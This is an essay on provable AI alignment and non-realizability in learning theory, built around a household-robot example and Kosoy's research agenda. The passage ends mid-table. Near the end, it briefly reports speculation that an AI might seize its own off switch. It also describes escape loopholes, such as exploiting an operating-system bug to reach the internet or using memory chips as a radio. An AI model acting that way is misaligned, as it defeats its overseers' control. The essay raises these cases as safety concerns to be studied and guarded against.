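# Whether Provable AI Alignment Needs a Learning Theory for Worlds Outside the Hypothesis Class

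## What a formal guarantee about a learning agent says

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that pursues the goals its designers or users intend. Most work on it is experimental. Researchers train a system, look for bad behaviour and change the training. A smaller group wants to describe an agent mathematically, state what they assume about the world it acts in, and prove that it behaves well in any world that meets those assumptions. Their tools come largely from learning theory, the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how well an algorithm can do when it must learn about its surroundings from data.

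Most theorems about learning agents assume realizability, meaning that the true description of the agent's surroundings is one of the descriptions the agent considers. Vanessa Kosoy, who works towards a general mathematical theory of agents, argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that nobody can assume this of a realistic agent, and that a satisfactory theory of guarantees has to cover the case where the assumption fails. A household robot is a simple example for explaining the terms used in this dispute.

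### A robot with three models of its house

Every morning the robot carries a basket of laundry to the washing machine, through either the hall or the kitchen. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the machine and 0 if something blocks its way.

The *environment* produces the observations that follow the robot's actions. Mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given everything that has happened so far and the action just taken. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its action, or the probabilities of its actions, after every history. "Always take the hall" and "toss a coin each morning" are both policies. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) shows step by step how a policy and an environment together give every history of a given length a definite probability. Expected reward is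 then a well-defined number that people can prove things about.

The designers have supplied three candidate models of the house.

| Model | Chance that the hall is clear | Chance that the kitchen is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Clear hall | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Clear kitchen | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Clutter everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These three models are the robot's *hypothesis class*, the set of descriptions of the environment that it considers. Its *prior* is the probability it assigns to each model before the first trip, say 1/2 for the clear-hall model and 1/4 for each of the other two. On the first morning the robot tries the hall and finds it blocked. The probability of a blocked hall was 0.1 under the clear-hall model and 0.5 under each of the others. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior by the probability of a blocked hall under that model, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The clear-hall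 model now has probability 1/6, and each of the others has 5/12.

If the house behaves as one of the three models describes, the environment is *realizable*. The prior then has a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives the true environment a probability above zero. Suppose instead that the family owns a dog that sleeps each night in whichever passage the robot used that morning. A robot that alternated between the routes would never fail. But in all three models the chance of a clear passage is the same every day, whatever the robot did the day before, so none of them describes this house. The environment is *non-realizable*, and the prior is *misspecified*, meaning that it gives the true environment probability zero. That probability stays at zero however many loads of laundry the robot carries, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

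A prior can also be merely *badly weighted*. Suppose the kitchen is the clear route, but the prior gives that model only one chance in a million. Each trip through the kitchen tends to raise the odds of the true model, and about forty trips will typically bring it level with its rivals, provided the robot makes them. So even a very small grain of truth can be enough. A prior is *misspecified* when it has no grain of truth at all, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) warns that Bayesian agents typically function well only when the true environment is in their hypothesis class.

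### Regret

To prove that an agent learns, one needs a measure of how badly it is doing. The usual one is *regret*, the reward that a stated benchmark would have earned minus the reward that the agent earned. The standard benchmark is the best policy for the true environment, the one an agent would follow if it knew the environment from the start. Write $\mu$ for the true environment, $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. The expected regret after $T$ steps is

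$$R_\mu(T)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big),$$

where the maximum runs over all policies $\pi'$. In the clear-hall house the best policy earns 0.9 per trip on average, and each trip through the kitchen costs 0.4. A robot that uses the kitchen on 30 of its first 100 mornings has an expected regret of 12 baskets.

A robot can't be expected to have zero regret, since it can only find out about the kitchen by going through it. In *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022), as in the field generally, a good learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than time. A *regret bound* is a proven ceiling on regret, and its most important feature is how fast it grows with time. A regret of $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than time, but a robot that tosses a coin every morning forever loses 0.2 per trip in the clear-hall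 house, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

| Trips ($T$) | Regret of $\sqrt{T}$ | Lost per trip | Regret of $0.2\,T$ | Lost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 200,000 | 0.2 |

The total loss of the robot with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ keeps growing, but its average loss per trip shrinks towards zero, so in the long run it earns as much per trip as a robot that had full information about the house from the start. Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ therefore counts as learning. The coin-tosser has regret of order $T$ and does not learn, because it performs exactly as badly on its millionth trip as on its first.

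A regret bound of the right shape can still be uninformative for a long time. In this house the robot cannot lose more than 0.4 per trip, so a bound of $\sqrt{T}$ rules nothing out until the seventh trip. The wait is longer in larger houses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) cites a well-known bound for Markov decision processes, environments in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is $dS\sqrt{AT}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the diameter, which is the expected number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for whichever pair of states takes longest. With 100 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, the bound is $2{,}000\sqrt{T}$. If rewards are between 0 and 1, it only drops below the worst possible regret after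 four million steps, or about 46 days at one step a second. The robot may well learn faster, because the bound has to cover every house of that size, including the hardest to learn.

A hypothesis class is *learnable* if a single policy has regret that grows more slowly than time in every environment of the class. The policy has to be the same throughout. "Always take the hall" has no regret at all in the clear-hall house, and loses 0.4 on every trip if the kitchen is the clear route. (Gelb uses a version for agents that value later rewards less than earlier ones: there, a class is learnable if regret can go to zero in all its environments as the agent grows more patient.)

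The robot's three models form a learnable class. They are bandits, environments in which the outcome depends only on the action just taken, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* sketches a policy that learns any class of bandits. The robot takes the route with the best record so far, but keeps trying the other one at a frequency that falls towards zero. It has to keep trying both routes. If it tested each one twenty times and then settled for good, it would have about a 0.2% chance of settling on the kitchen in the clear-hall house. It would then lose 0.4 per trip forever, so its expected regret would grow slowly but in proportion to time. Other classes cannot be learned by any policy, because they contain *traps*, irreversible transitions after which good reward can no longer be reached.

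### Good on average, or good in this house

A learnability theorem gives a *frequentist* guarantee: the agent does well in each environment of the class. A *Bayesian* guarantee is weaker, and covers only the average over the prior. Write $w(\nu)$ for the prior probability of environment $\nu$. Bayesian regret is the weighted sum

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,R_\nu(T).$$

Suppose the clear-hall model has a prior of 0.98, each of the others has a prior of 0.01, and the robot takes the hall on all of its first 100 trips. It has no regret in the clear-hall house, or in the cluttered house, where both routes are equally poor. In the clear-kitchen house its regret is 40. Its Bayesian regret is therefore only 0.01 × 40, or 0.4 of a basket in 100 trips, even though, if the kitchen is the clear route, the family gets 50 baskets when it could have had 90.

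How far apart can the two guarantees drift? Regret against the best policy is never negative, so no single term of the sum can exceed the whole, and therefore

$$R_\nu(T)\;\le\;\frac{\text{Bayesian regret}}{w(\nu)}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.4 divided by 0.01, which is exactly the 40 baskets lost. A guarantee about the average thus implies a guarantee about each environment, but the guarantee is weaker for environments with lower prior probability. If the true model had a prior probability of one in a million, the bound would be a million times the average. If its prior probability were zero, the division would be undefined, and the average would put no limit on the loss in the actual house.

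Inside the hypothesis class, the gap between the average guarantee and the guarantee for each environment closes with time. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that, for a countable class and a prior that gives every member some weight, average regret under the prior vanishes in the long run exactly when regret vanishes in each environment. If the class is learnable, *Bayes-optimal* policies, which are best on average under the prior, learn it. A designer who trusts such a class can therefore have both guarantees in the long run by using a Bayes-optimal policy.

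Kosoy nonetheless puts frequentist guarantees near the centre of her programme. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average across an ensemble of possible universes, but "we only observe one universe", and a good average does not explain why the agent should do well in that one. Likewise, the family with the robot lives in one house, and the robot's average over all the houses its designers thought possible does not explain why it should do well in theirs. She adds that to have learned a fact is to behave optimally given that fact, which is what a frequentist guarantee establishes, along with an estimate of how much data the learning takes. For an AI that has to learn what people value, that estimate determines whether the plan is practical. She also argues that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. This hints at some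 guarantee that holds well beyond the conditions of selection, but leaves open what that guarantee would be.

A committed Bayesian can reply that if the prior accurately represents the designers' uncertainty, the average is the right thing to maximize and no further guarantee is needed. This reply is hard to fault when someone actually holds the prior, but it is much less convincing when the prior was chosen for mathematical convenience. The best-known ideal agent shows how much can depend on the choice of prior.

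### AIXI

The agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and which Kosoy takes as her starting point. Its hypothesis class contains every computable environment, meaning every environment that some computer program could simulate. Its prior is the *Solomonoff prior*, a formal version of Occam's razor, in which an environment's weight falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes twenty more bits to describe than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy for a mixture of all these environments, each weighted by its prior. No program can compute this policy exactly, so AIXI serves as a theoretical ideal.

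*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that AIXI, the Bayesian ideal, earns the highest possible expected reward under the Solomonoff prior but does not earn the most in every individual environment. Hutter conceded in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the loss bounds for the corresponding ideal predictor have no counterpart for an agent that acts. AIXI does not always catch up with the best agent for its environment, even in the long run. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent starts out almost certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. A robot that believes this about leaving the hall never tries the kitchen, so it never sees the evidence that it is wrong. It fails because its prior is badly weighted, even though its hypothesis class contains the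 true environment.

Better exploration helps. Leike studied an agent that repeatedly draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that one were true. He proved that its performance approaches that of the best policy. If mistakes are also recoverable and the agent's discounting of later rewards meets mild conditions, its regret grows more slowly than time. This frequentist guarantee covers a very broad class of environments, but it assumes that the true environment belongs to that class.

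### What a proof would buy

Kosoy compares the role of such proofs to their role in cryptography. Cryptographers usually prove that anyone who could break a cipher could also solve some other problem, rather than that nobody can break it. The other problem might be factoring very large numbers, for which decades of effort have produced no fast method on conventional computers. A user who accepts the proof can worry about whether factoring is hard instead of about the details of the cipher. Other risks remain, such as Kosoy's example of a user who picks a birthday as a password, but they are now listed and people can check them one at a time.

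A proof of alignment would move doubt from an AI design to the proof's stated assumptions. Without a proof, confidence in the design rests on a chain of informal arguments, any of which may be wrong or hide an unstated assumption. In a 2024 interview with Petillo, Kosoy said that well-supported conjectures, like those cryptographers rely on, would be enough instead of finished proofs.

A regret bound would be only part of such a proof. It applies to whatever reward the agent maximizes, and if that reward is wrong, a fast learner is worse than a slow one. Kosoy told Petillo that AIXI, if someone could run it, would be very unsafe unless its designers found the right goal to give it. Regret also measures total loss, so a bound of $\sqrt{T}$ allows an agent to keep making mistakes forever, provided they become rarer. For systems where one small error could be catastrophic, Taylor and colleagues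 (2016), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had in mind a stricter guarantee that the system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

Still, the comparison with cryptography helps show why realizability matters so much. Cryptographers rely on assumptions that have survived determined attack, whereas the learning theorist assumes that the true environment is in the class, which is plainly false in the house with the dog. The theorem about the three models remains true there, but the family can conclude nothing from it. Leike considers the assumption "rather weak" when the class is as large as all computable environments. Kosoy answers that an agent running on real hardware cannot work with such a class and must use hypotheses far simpler than the world. Does provable alignment then need a learning theory for worlds outside the hypothesis class, or can it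 rely on theorems that either keep the true environment inside the class or avoid modelling the world altogether?

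## The argument that no agent can hold an exact model of its world

Kosoy's answer to Leike is the first step in her case for a new kind of learning theory. The whole argument needs four premises.

- P1: No hypothesis class that an agent can feasibly use contains the real world.
- P2: A theorem that assumes realizability therefore implies nothing about how the agent will do in the real world.
- P3: This matters in practice, because an agent whose hypotheses are all false may do terribly, and not just a little worse than the theorem promised.
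- P4: No guarantee that avoids modelling the world would be enough to make advanced AI safe.

Each premise rules out a way to avoid the conclusion. Without P1, designers could keep adding hypotheses until the true one was among them. Without P3, the existing theorems would be only slightly wrong, and few people would mind. Without P4, designers could get their guarantee without changing learning theory. P2 is nearly a point of logic, but it covers fewer theorems than one might expect.

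Kosoy had formulated P1 by 2018, when she first described her agenda. She listed it among AIXI's flaws and called it *irreflexivity*: the hypotheses have to be computationally simpler than the agent, while the universe, which contains the agent, has to be more complex. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reached the same difficulty by asking what it means for an agent to be a physical part of the world it is trying to change. By 2021 Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can leave parts of the world undescribed. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, presents it as a solution to non-realizability. Kosoy's 2023 restatement of the argument mainly emphasizes the amount of computation required. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*,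 sorts the argument by the situations in which it arises.

### The cost of planning with a hypothesis

In the 2023 version, an agent must be able to compute a good policy for every hypothesis in its class, since any of them might turn out to be the right one. If the laundry robot becomes convinced that one of its models is right, it has to work out how to act well in the house that model describes, using the hardware it has. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, this usually means that the agent has enough computing power to simulate each of its hypotheses, and we can't assume that a class limited in this way contains the real world.

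Even in one house, thirty objects that can each be in any of ten places have $10^{30}$ possible arrangements. A robot that treated every arrangement as a separate state could not store a table of them, and the regret bound $dS\sqrt{AT}$, with a diameter of 10 and four actions, would not rule out any amount of regret for the first $4\times10^{62}$ steps. So the designers give the robot a coarser, false model, perhaps one in which a passage is either clear or blocked.

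They cannot avoid this by including every conceivable house in the class and using the data to choose among them. Gelb cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner can succeed unless it leaves out some possible environments from the start.

This reasoning does not depend on where the agent is, so it would apply equally to an agent outside the world that acted on it by remote control.

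### An agent inside its own world

Demski and Garrabrant compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she acts on. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and never has to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world. To model it in every detail, she would have to model herself in every detail too, and her model of herself alone would be as big as she is.

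As an argument about storage, this has a gap, because a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. A few lines of code, for example, can print a billion digits of pi. Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, yet be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Such an agent would have the right hypothesis. But if it could not compute how probable the hypothesis made its latest observation, it could not tell how much to believe the hypothesis, and so could not use it. An agent's small size therefore matters mainly because it limits how much the agent can compute.

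Gelb extends the reasoning to agents that rewrite their own code. Such an agent needs a model of itself to predict what a rewrite will do, and the model would have to be perfect for the environment to be realizable. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Daniel Filan asked Kosoy why an agent can't have a perfect model of itself, and she gave two reasons. The agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them and does not fit into its own hypothesis space. Also, if someone tells an agent what it is going to do, it may do the opposite. *Embedded Agency* gives a similar example, in which someone maps a road that is still under construction, and the builders read the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong.

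These reasons rule out only a complete forecast. An agent can't always work out in advance what it will do, but it can still have a complete description of itself. A program can contain its own full source code, by a standard trick called quining, and Demski and Garrabrant use such programs in their examples. An agent also doesn't need a complete forecast to modify itself usefully, just as a programmer can fix a bug without predicting everything the program will do. Gelb's argument does establish that a theorem assuming realizability will not cover an agent that rewrites itself.

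The regress between two agents is harder to avoid. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob is simulating Alice, neither simulation ever finishes, and faster hardware doesn't help if both of them have it. In Gelb's version, if a powerful predictor called Omega can model Bob perfectly, Bob cannot model Omega perfectly, because his model would have to include Omega's complete model of him. Even AIXI has this problem, since a world containing a second AIXI is not computable and so lies outside AIXI's enormous hypothesis class.

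Demski and Garrabrant say that realizability may be unrealistic for a single learner but is usually at least consistent. It can be contradictory when there are several learners. If two rock-paper-scissors players each predicted the other's move perfectly and played whatever beats it, both would have to win. Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting the players randomize, and an idealized device called a reflective oracle extends this solution to agents that learn about each other.

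The regress requires agents of roughly equal power, because Omega can model Bob exactly if Bob is simple enough. It is therefore a strong reason to doubt realizability for an AI that has to deal with other advanced AIs, but a weaker one for an AI surrounded by simpler machines.

### Does a learner have to simulate what it learns about?

Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on learning theory, doubts that irreflexivity is as much of an obstacle as Gelb makes it out to be. He accepts that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself, but asks when learning requires an exact simulation.

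His example is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. An unknown function assigns a whole number to every graph, and the learner has to identify the function from two hypotheses. The number is either the size of the largest clique, a group of points that are all joined to each other, or the size of the largest independent set, a group in which no two points are joined. Both are hard to compute for large graphs, and most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. An efficient learner therefore cannot simulate either hypothesis. But if it can choose which graphs to ask about, it can ask about one in which every point is joined to every other. With five points, the largest clique has size 5 and the largest independent set has size 1, so a single answer identifies the function. Pathak concludes that the difficulty of learning must depend on the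 complexity of the class as a whole, not the complexity of its individual members.

The person who replied to him called this true but "mostly immaterial", adding that, outside contrived examples, people rarely find a class that is feasible to learn but contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. Designers need a learning algorithm because they do not already know everything about the universe, so they have to start from a very broad and uninformative class. It seems extremely implausible that a class they could specify in practice, and that an agent could feasibly learn, would also contain an exact description of the real universe.

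That is a judgement of plausibility, not a proof, but it is hard to disagree with. The example also shows less than it seems to. Once Pathak's learner has its answer, it knows which function it is facing, but it may be no better than before at finding the number when given a new graph with 500 points. If its reward depends on that number, it can know the truth and still fall far short of the best policy. Pathak therefore has a good case against Gelb's statement that an agent cannot even *specify* a hypothesis more complex than itself, since his learner does so in one line, but not against Kosoy's version, which requires that the agent be able to act well on each hypothesis.

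Kosoy's version also has a gap, at the word "usually", because an agent can sometimes act perfectly in a world it cannot simulate. The robot may have a window onto a street full of people whose movements no computer could predict, but if the street never affects the laundry, the best policy is as easy to find as before. Learning theorists know of other cases where a learner can have one ability without a related one. *Learning to Create Is as Hard as Learning to Appreciate* considers a learner that sees samples from an unknown distribution and must learn either to produce new samples or to compute the probability of a given one. The paper cites a class of distributions for which, under reasonable assumptions, the first is easy and the second is hard. Bayes' rule needs the probabilities, so a learner could imitate such a process well without being able to weigh it as a hypothesis.

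P1 is therefore a well-supported generalization about the classes people can actually build, provided that "contains the real world" means containing an exact description of it. A designer can accept P1 and still hope that a hypothesis that is right about the laundry but wrong about the street will be good enough.

### When the assumption fails

P2 is trivially true of any one theorem, because a theorem guarantees nothing when its assumption is false. Pathak made the same complaint about a proposal to prove safety guarantees from a model of the world, saying that if nobody knows what happens when the real world deviates from the model, "then we have a problem". He would prefer guarantees like those for classifiers in learning theory, which hold for any source of data, provided the source is the same in training and testing.

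Kosoy told Filan that Bayesian reasoning has no guarantees when the prior is misspecified, except for some that assume an *ergodic* environment, roughly one that settles into a stable statistical pattern. She noted that the real world will do that when it reaches thermodynamic equilibrium, at the heat death of the universe.

This is a little too strong for agents that only predict. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian predictor can never do much worse than any hypothesis in its class, whether or not the class contains the truth, but the optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. Kosoy similarly notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the theory of non-realizable learning is rich for classification and round-by-round prediction but much less developed for reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions change what happens next. So P2 is mostly a problem for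 theorems about agents that act, which are the theorems alignment needs.

P3 is a claim about the size of the damage, which varies widely. Suppose the hall is clear 89% of the time, and the clear-hall model gives a probability of 90%. The model is false, but the robot still takes the hall and loses nothing.

The result is different if the dog sleeps in whichever passage the robot last used. Suppose the robot starts with its original prior, both passages are clear on the first day, and it always takes the route its current beliefs favour. It gets through, tries the same passage the next day and finds the dog, switches passages and gets through, and then finds the dog again. It delivers every second basket forever, although alternating passages would deliver all of them, and it becomes almost certain that there is clutter everywhere.

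According to *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, how likely an agent is to do something very stupid in an environment outside its class depends on how the designers selected the policy, on the class and the real environment, and on what one means by very stupid. Kosoy's agenda is more ambitious than estimating those odds. It aims to find out whether a moderately broad class could be enough to guarantee that the agent avoids such behaviour in any environment. Someone who expects most real misfits to be like the 89% hall has little use for such a guarantee, so much of the dispute is about which sort of misfit is typical.

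### An aspect of agency that nobody understands

Kosoy also has an argument for why non-realizability matters to alignment that does not depend on these details. If nobody understands some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI that lacks it is probably not capable enough to protect humanity. An AI that has it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target that designers are likely to miss if they do not understand why or how their AI has something so significant. Here the unexplained ability is acting sensibly in a world too complex to model, which people do every day.

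The first half of this dilemma matters only if the AI's job is to protect humanity, which for Kosoy mainly means protecting it from unaligned AI. It doesn't matter if a laundry robot lacks many aspects of agency. The second half assumes that designers who don't understand an ability will probably fail to direct it as they intend. But engineers often get good results from things they only partly understand, by testing them and fixing what goes wrong. Kosoy replies that without an underlying theory it is very hard to know whether test results will carry over to new domains, scales and architectures. That is a serious worry about systems that will face untested situations, but it shows only that a theory would help, not that alignment is improbable without one.

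The dilemma also applies equally to every open question about agency. Kosoy intends this and says any fundamental question about agency is relevant to alignment. But this means the dilemma gives no basis for deciding whether to work on non-realizability before, for example, traps or the question of how an AI can value things it never observes.

The same picture of the AI's job supports P4. Kosoy fears systems that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to pursue unaligned goals, and she expects any AI that protects people from them to need models just as sophisticated. If so, a guarantee that doesn't involve modelling the world would cover only systems too weak to protect people. The argument depends on this forecast about what safety will require as much as on any mathematics. Someone who only wants an assistant that stays close to what a trusted person would do can accept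 P1, P2 and P3 and still see no need for the new theory.

### How much of alignment the argument concerns

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who has written a long and sympathetic account of Kosoy's programme, divides it into three parts. The first is the proof that a learning algorithm will score well on some objective. The second is the choice of what to prove, which comes down to finding the right objective. The third is the loopholes, or ways a system could do harm that the proof does not cover. Byrnes puts non-realizability in the first part, along with traps. He does not dispute P1, since an exact model of the universe would have to cover some $10^{80}$ atoms, including those of the computer that runs the AI.

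He illustrates the division with one of Kosoy's own proposals, in which an AI helps a person with a difficult task and must not make failure more likely than if she worked alone. The two share a keyboard, and she regularly reports how likely she thinks she is to succeed or fail. The AI learns to predict what she would do next and how she would later rate the results. It then samples, say, five courses of action from its model of her behaviour and takes the one it expects her to rate highest. If her own behaviour has at most a 1% chance of disaster in the next hour, the chance that any of the five samples is disastrous is at most 5%. The AI takes over only when the expected gain outweighs that extra risk.

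Realizability matters here at one point, where the proof needs a learning theory to bound the error in the AI's imperfect predictions of her. No such theory can show that her estimates of her own chances are good, or that this is the right thing to ask of an AI.

Byrnes also doubts that the proof can be as simple as Kosoy hopes. A Bayesian learner in its simplest form is a list of hypotheses, each with a probability, and such a list has no goals. He suspects that an AI able to invent new concepts would have to learn which thoughts are worth having, by something like trial and reward, and that such a system might seize control of its own off switch to keep learning. If he is right, proving a regret bound for the system would first require solving the problem of what it is trying to do, which a theory of non-realizable learning would not solve.

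Kosoy replied that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have average regret that vanishes in the long run under some natural prior. She includes algorithms that train deep neural networks, although nobody can yet say what their prior is. This would make P1 a claim about neural networks as well as explicit Bayesian agents, but it is still a conjecture.

The loopholes are less separate from the proof than Byrnes's division suggests. His examples are an AI that exploits an operating system bug to get onto the internet, and one that manipulates its own memory chips to send out radio signals. As a defence, Kosoy suggests running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them but makes it enormously slower. A theorem about what the AI types assumes that the AI affects the world only by typing. It does not cover a world in which the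 memory chips can act as a radio transmitter, so this too is a case of non-realizability, and a regret bound for the typed output would not reveal it.

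## Counterexamples: what a Bayesian learner does when the truth is left out

The robot in the house with the dog lost half its laundry, but one example cannot settle P3. This section begins with the guarantees a Bayesian learner has when its hypothesis class contains the truth.

### Merging with the truth

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the basic theorem in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* introduces it with two agents who start with different beliefs and watch the same stream of data forever. Their probabilities come together if one agent's beliefs *dominate* the other's, meaning that the second agent assigns probability zero to every event to which the first assigns probability zero.

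To apply this to learning, put the true environment $\mu$ in the place of the second agent. The first is the learner, whose overall forecast $\xi$ is the average of its hypotheses weighted by the prior. If $\mu$ has prior weight $w$, then $\xi(D)\ge w\,\mu(D)$ for every event $D$, so $\xi$ can only rule out what $\mu$ rules out. A grain of truth is therefore enough for domination, and with probability one

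$$\sup_{D}\ \big|\,\xi(D\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)-\mu(D\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\big|\;\longrightarrow\;0 .$$

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls this quantity the total variation distance. It is the largest disagreement between the two about any event in the whole future, so the learner ends up right about both the next observation and the next million. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that domination is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient.

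The theorem covers only what happens under the policy the agent follows. Suppose the laundry robot lives in the clear-kitchen house, but its owners make it take the hall every day. Its clear-kitchen and clutter-everywhere models both give the hall a 0.5 chance of being clear. The robot soon rejects the clear-hall model, and its forecasts for the hall become correct. But trips through the hall can't distinguish the other two models, so they keep the equal weights they started with. The robot continues to put the chance of a clear kitchen at 0.7, when it is really 0.9. Similarly, AIXI with a dogmatic prior may make excellent forecasts about the one thing it ever does and still be wrong about the alternatives.

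A learner also can't use the theorem to check its own prior. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on a Bayesian reading, the result only shows that one forecaster is certain the two sets of forecasts will converge. The robot in the house with the dog would be equally certain, because it is sure that one of its three models is true.

### Coins that fit no hypothesis

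Gelb's examples involve a learner that watches an endless series of coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, and it starts out treating every bias as equally likely. If $h$ of the first $n$ flips are heads, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2},$$

a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession.

If the coin really has a fixed bias of 0.7, the fraction of heads tends to 0.7 and the forecast follows it. (Strictly, a prior spread over all biases gives each single bias probability zero. What matters in such a class is that every small interval around the true bias has some probability. The learner's forecast for the next flip then converges, although merging in Blackwell and Dubins's stronger sense fails. The learner always gives probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency is exactly 0.7, and that event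 is certain.)

Now suppose the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails. No hypothesis in the class describes this, and the forecast settles at 1/2. The learner misses an obvious pattern, but 1/2 is the best approximation available to it. The false class does little harm to someone who only needs to know how many heads to expect in the next thousand flips, because the forecast still gives the right answer.

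In Gelb's third case, the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

| Run just finished | Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
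| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

The forecast swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Each new run begins with the learner favouring the wrong side, and it takes roughly the first third of the run to switch. The stretches of error therefore get longer as the runs do. In the first million or so flips, a learner that always bets on the side it favours loses about 350,000 times, while simply betting that each flip will repeat the last one loses about 20 times.

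That learner at least had a wide choice of biases. A narrower class can behave more strangely. Take a fair coin and a learner with only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3, with equal prior weight. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. After any number of flips, the odds are therefore

$$2^{\,\text{heads}-\text{tails}} .$$

The exponent follows a random walk, going up or down by one with each toss of a fair coin. After 10,000 tosses, a gap of 70 between heads and tails is ordinary, and it gives odds of about $10^{21}$ to one. The learner is then practically certain of a hypothesis that is no better than its rival. Because the walk returns to zero infinitely often, the learner will later become just as certain of the other hypothesis, and it never settles on either.

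Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, work through the same case with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8, then set the true bias to 0.6, so that 0.8 is the better of the two. The learner eventually finds 0.8, but slowly. After 50 flips, there is roughly a 10% chance that the evidence does not favour 0.8. If the true bias were 0.8, that chance would be below one in ten thousand. They add that the problem disappears if the learner considers every bias between 0.2 and 0.8, since the class then contains the truth.

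The random walk does limited harm if the learner only forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant describe a bound on the learner's loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The learner falls behind either hypothesis by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight, which here is one bit in total. But they also list failures that this bound does not prevent when the truth is outside the class. The posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities may not match frequencies, and estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad. Estimates of hidden quantities and of cause and effect may fail too. An agent that plans ahead usually relies on several of the things that can fail here.

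### The closest hypothesis may be a dangerous one

The two-hypothesis coin is unusual because its hypotheses are equally good. More generally, Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. If the set has several members, the posterior may keep shifting among them, as the fair coin illustrates.

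The members of Berk's set are the hypotheses closest to the truth in *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If the truth gives outcome $x$ the probability $\mu(x)$ and a hypothesis gives it $\nu(x)$, the divergence is

$$D(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\sum_x \mu(x)\,\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)} .$$

The divergence $D(\mu\|\nu)$ is how much better, on average, the truth $\mu$ predicts each observation than the hypothesis $\nu$ does. For independent observations, the logarithm of the odds of $\nu_1$ against $\nu_2$ grows on average by $D(\mu\|\nu_2)-D(\mu\|\nu_1)$ per observation. By the law of large numbers, the posterior therefore concentrates on the closer hypothesis, even if it is only slightly closer. For the fair coin the difference is zero, so the log odds follow a random walk with no drift.

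By Berk's result, a Bayesian learner whose hypothesis class excludes the truth will converge on the hypotheses nearest to it. Whether this is reassuring depends on how "nearest" is measured.

Suppose an agent can insure a ship's voyages. It earns a premium of 1 for each voyage it insures and pays 5,000 if the ship sinks. It can also decline, and it sees how every voyage turns out, including those it declines. The ship leaves on time with probability 0.9 and sinks with probability 0.001, whether or not it left on time. The agent has two models.

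| | Leaves on time | Sinks | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.004 |
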